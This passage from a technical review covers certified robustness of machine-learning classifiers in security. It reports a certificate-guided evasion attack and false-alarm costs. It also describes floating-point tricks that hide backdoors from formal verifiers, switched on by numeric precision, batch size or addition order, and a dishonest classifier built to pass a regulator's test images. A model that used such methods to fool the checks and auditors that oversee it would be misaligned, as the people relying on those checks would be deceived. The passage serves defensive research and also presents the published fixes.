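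Once the label changes, the attack turns back towards the original image to make the alteration smaller. The misclassified point also has a certified radius, and every point within it is misclassified. If the misclassified point is at distance 1.5 from the original and has a certified radius of 0.4, the attack can jump back to a distance of just over 1.1 without checking anything in between.

The table compares the attack with PGD and several other attacks on classifiers protected by randomized smoothing at σ = 0.5. Sizes are ℓ2 distances, and the last three columns cover successful attacks only.

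| Data set | Attack | Success rate | Median size | Excess over certified radius | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certificate-guided | 90% | 2.02 | 82% | 0.34 s |
| | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% | 2.04 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 56% | 0.53 s |
| | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% | 2.17 s |
| ImageNet | Certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 127% | 4.49 s |
| | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% | 51.46 s |

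The certificates remained valid because the guided attack works outside the certified radius. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, its alterations were 7% to 10% smaller than PGD's, and it found them four to six times as fast. The difference on ImageNet looks larger but is harder to interpret, because the guided attack succeeded on fewer images. If it failed on the harder ones, its median alteration would be smaller for that reason alone. Comparing how far the alterations exceed the certified radius partly corrects for this and still favours the guided attack. It also did better than PGD in a smaller test on an MNIST network certified with interval bounds.

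Cullen and colleagues advise operators to release only the predicted class. Hiding the radius isn't enough, because anyone who knows the vote shares and σ can calculate it, and the attack still outperformed competing attacks when σ was only an estimate. This advice helps against an attacker who can query the classifier but has no copy of it, although such an attacker can still train a substitute with more work. An attacker who has a copy can compute the certificates directly.

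The practical harm depends on whether smaller alterations help the attacker. They do if a person or an anomaly detector checks for tampering. Malware authors can usually add as many bytes as they like, so a 10% smaller alteration helps them little.

### False alarms

Certified training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and in security much of that loss can come from false alarms. Chen and colleagues' PDF classifier had a false positive rate of 0.56% after certified training, compared with 0.07% after ordinary training. Because harmless files vastly outnumber malicious ones, even small rates like these can produce many false alarms.

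Suppose a scanner checks one million files, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are malicious. The certified classifier would flag about 5,600 of the 999,000 harmless files, so even if it caught every malicious one, fewer than one alarm in six would be real. The ordinary classifier would raise about 700 false alarms. If an analyst needs five minutes to clear each false alarm, the certified classifier's would take about 466 hours and the ordinary classifier's about 58. The version of the PDF classifier that was also trained against insertions everywhere has a false positive rate of 1.89%, which would produce almost 19,000 false alarms.

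An operator could raise the alarm threshold, but would then miss more malware and lose some certificates. Mangal and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that accuracy and robustness don't conflict in principle. They reject a well-known theoretical argument for such a conflict because it assumes overlapping classes, where two nearly identical inputs can have different correct labels. Classes in standard image data sets don't overlap at the usual radii.

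In security data, two files a few edits apart can have different correct labels, because a short script can turn a harmless document into a malicious one. A classifier that keeps the same label across those edits must be wrong about one of the files. For example, if a PDF's only malicious content is in one subtree, removing that subtree makes the file harmless, but a classifier certified against deleting any one subtree must still call it malicious. Insertion is safer to certify, because adding harmless pages to a malicious file doesn't normally make it harmless.

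### Speed and changing threats

Certifying live inputs requires a fast method. Random deletion took 65 hours to certify about 14,000 programs, so a million programs would take more than six months on the same hardware. Complete verifiers are also slow; Mangal and colleagues cite tools that took up to five minutes per image and settled at most 80% of cases on a small, adversarially trained network. They conclude that certification is mainly useful when training has prepared the network for a fast check, so they favour Lipschitz networks.

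Buyers have little help choosing a method. Cullen and colleagues complain that papers rarely compare running time, memory and how well methods run in parallel. Smoothing, for instance, needs only enough memory for the model, while interval methods may need only one pass but use much more memory. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, runs its tools on common hardware but does not compare them with smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

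Spam and malware also change from month to month, so defenders have to retrain. A certificate applies to one set of weights, so every update voids the old certificates. Nor does certified accuracy on last year's malware limit the error rate on this year's, because the theorem about test sets assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution. Global properties such as monotonicity still hold when the traffic changes, but each new model needs its own proof. Training with such a proof typically took days for Chen and colleagues' spam URL classifiers.

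In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023) also discuss certification, but in the everyday sense, where an accredited body audits a product. They similarly conclude that certificates must be updated as a model adapts to drifting data and new requirements. Their proposed audit covers the training data, the training process and the finished model. When they tried it on a malware detector, they found no poisoned training examples, but the developers had used neither smoothing nor adversarial training, and the detector missed every adversarial sample. The audit involves checking for good practice and running attacks, but doesn't require a mathematical proof of robustness.

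### When rounding breaks the proof

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after almost every operation. The difference is usually tiny for an honestly built network. The danger is greater when the model's supplier wants it to pass a check it should fail.

Szász and colleagues showed how such a supplier could hide a backdoor. A neuron that computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ gives different results in single and double precision, so it can act as a switch that changes the network's behaviour at only one of those precisions. Other switches respond to the order in which the computer adds numbers, which depends on the hardware, the software and even the number of images in each batch. On a graphics processor, one backdoored MNIST network was 98.11% accurate when it classified images ten at a time and 0.11% accurate when it classified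 them one at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups, including several based on β-CROWN. All ten caught the backdoor in that network but missed one triggered by a precision other than the one the verifier used. Six also missed a backdoor that depended on the order of addition and activated in one of the eight environments tested. Interval bounds would be safe if the verifier followed the same order and precision as the deployed network. On hardware where the order varies from run to run, the verifier would have to cover every possible order, and they suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

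Lipschitz certificates normally underestimate robustness, which leaves some slack for rounding and may make them safer. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier whose code had a formal proof of correctness. For ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search at the radii used in practice found no ordinary 8-bit images that broke a certificate.

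Murray then tampered with the MNIST network by adding one million to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly. But in single precision, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding removes the detail that separates the classes. The network still labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same tampering produced at least 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

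The remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the perturbation set and require that much extra margin. Murray's certifier does this in 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, and it rejected every false certificate in the tests. In single precision, the extra margin lowered certified accuracy from 95.40% to 95.17% on MNIST and from 35.95% to 16.96% on CIFAR-10. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.52%. In double precision, the extra margin did not lower certified accuracy. The method so far handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and Murray leaves hardware-specific shortcuts in the arithmetic to future work.

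Smoothing has a stranger weakness. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics*, noticed that rounding leaves traces of the original value in a noisy copy. Their example classifier takes a single number $x$ and checks whether

$$(x-a)+a=x,\qquad a=210/255,$$

which is always true in exact arithmetic. On a computer it was true for practically all noisy copies of $a$ but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. Smoothing therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around $a$, although the prediction is different at 0, only 0.82 away.

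Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images by building a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Smoothing certifies this classifier at radius 3 on all 1,000 chosen test images, even though each image has an adversarial example within distance 1. A dishonest company that had obtained a regulator's test images could use this classifier for those images and an ordinary one for everything else. Voráček and Hein also give a corrected procedure that adds almost no computation for images. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the corrected certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so the flaw matters mainly when someone exploits it.

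An attacker can also exploit rounding without altering the model. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, step from an input towards the decision boundary by the full certified radius, then try many neighbouring floating-point values. They broke up to 23% of certificates for a linear classifier on MNIST and up to 15% for a neural network. These rates count an alteration as within the radius if its computed length is. When they used a strict bound on the true length instead, the rates fell, but not to zero. Many of the successful alterations were only just inside the radius, so in practice the attacker gains almost nothing over stepping just outside it. Subtracting a small fixed margin from the radius isn't a reliable fix, because the rounding error depends on the data and the model. Jin and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards.

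Rounding can undermine even the monotone classifiers proposed for malware detection. The SoftSign activation never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that it sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. A detector that uses it could give a slightly lower malice score after an attacker adds content. Tools that verify the program code itself account for rounding, but they don't scale well to large networks.

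### Poisoned training data

A certificate against evasion applies to a network that has already been trained. An attacker who tampers with the training data can change the network itself, and the verifier will then certify whatever that network has learned. Protection against such poisoning needs a separate guarantee that covers every model training could have produced from altered data.

*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) certifies the predictions of very small networks against tampering with the training data. The user first defines the data sets that the attacker could have created, for instance by changing every feature by at most ε. The method then finds the smallest and largest value that each weight could have after training. It certifies a test prediction if every combination of weights within those limits gives the same label. Otherwise the model abstains.

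Earlier methods tracked the weights with interval arithmetic, which can overestimate how much the weights vary during training. Suppose a weight $w$ lies between 1 and 2, its gradient equals $w$, and the learning rate is 0.1. The updated weight is $w-0.1w=0.9w$, which lies between 0.9 and 1.8, so the width of the interval shrinks from 1 to 0.9. Interval arithmetic treats $w$ and $0.1w$ as unrelated and gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.9, so the width grows to 1.1. Over many updates, the intervals can grow until they are useless.

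MIBP-Cert avoids this by writing a whole training step as one optimization problem. The constraints describe the permitted data, the network's outputs, the loss, the gradients and the update. Products of unknowns, such as a weight times an input, make the problem bilinear, and the on-or-off state of each ReLU adds yes-or-no variables. A solver minimizes and then maximizes each updated weight to find its range. Only these ranges carry over to the next step, so the method still loses some precision, but much less than before.

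On Two Moons, an artificial data set with two interlocking classes, MIBP-Cert reached 81.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.01, compared with 71.5% and 69.0% for the two earlier methods. At radii ten and a hundred times smaller, all three methods performed about equally. On a breast cancer data set at a radius of 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% of test cases correctly, compared with 38% for the one earlier method tested.

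The user can also describe more realistic errors. Lorenz and colleagues tested this on 714 responses to a health survey of older adults, some of whom had left questions unanswered. When they allowed every missing answer in the training data to take any valid value, 95.8% of test predictions could not change. When they assumed that people might have overstated their mental health by one grade, the figure was 91.5%. The model was right only 56.3% of the time to begin with, which means that many of these stable predictions were wrong.

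The method is far too slow for the classifiers used in security. Each training step requires solving two optimization problems per weight. For a network with about 100 weights, the first five passes through 100 training points took an average of 19 seconds each at the smallest radius tested, compared with about a hundredth of a second for interval arithmetic. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker's data set has the same number of examples as the original, so it doesn't cover someone who submits extra files to a malware collection. Other defences, which train many models on different parts of the data and combine their predictions by voting, can handle some attacks of that kind.

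A poisoning certificate of this type assumes that the test input is unaltered, and an evasion certificate assumes the same of the training data. FullCert, an earlier method by the same three researchers, covers changes to both, but it uses interval arithmetic, which tends to diverge.

### Is anyone using certified classifiers?

There is little sign that certified training is used in security practice. Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences were "not widely adopted", and that companies were willing to deploy models known to be vulnerable. In 2025, Cullen and colleagues wrote that certification projects were still at "low levels of technology readiness". Neither paper names a certified classifier in everyday use, but neither surveys companies, so some private use is possible. Researchers have used collected data to test certified detectors for malware, spam and network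 attacks, but these tests don't show how the detectors would perform against attackers who can watch the system and adapt.

Regulation may create some demand. Voráček and Hein expect the European Union's AI Act, which requires a degree of robustness in safety-critical systems, to lead inspectors to ask for certified accuracy. Cullen and colleagues think better software would help, and point to OpenDP as an example. OpenDP is a shared library for differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics without exposing individuals. Its contributors check both the code and the proofs behind it, and it quickly gained users among researchers and developers.
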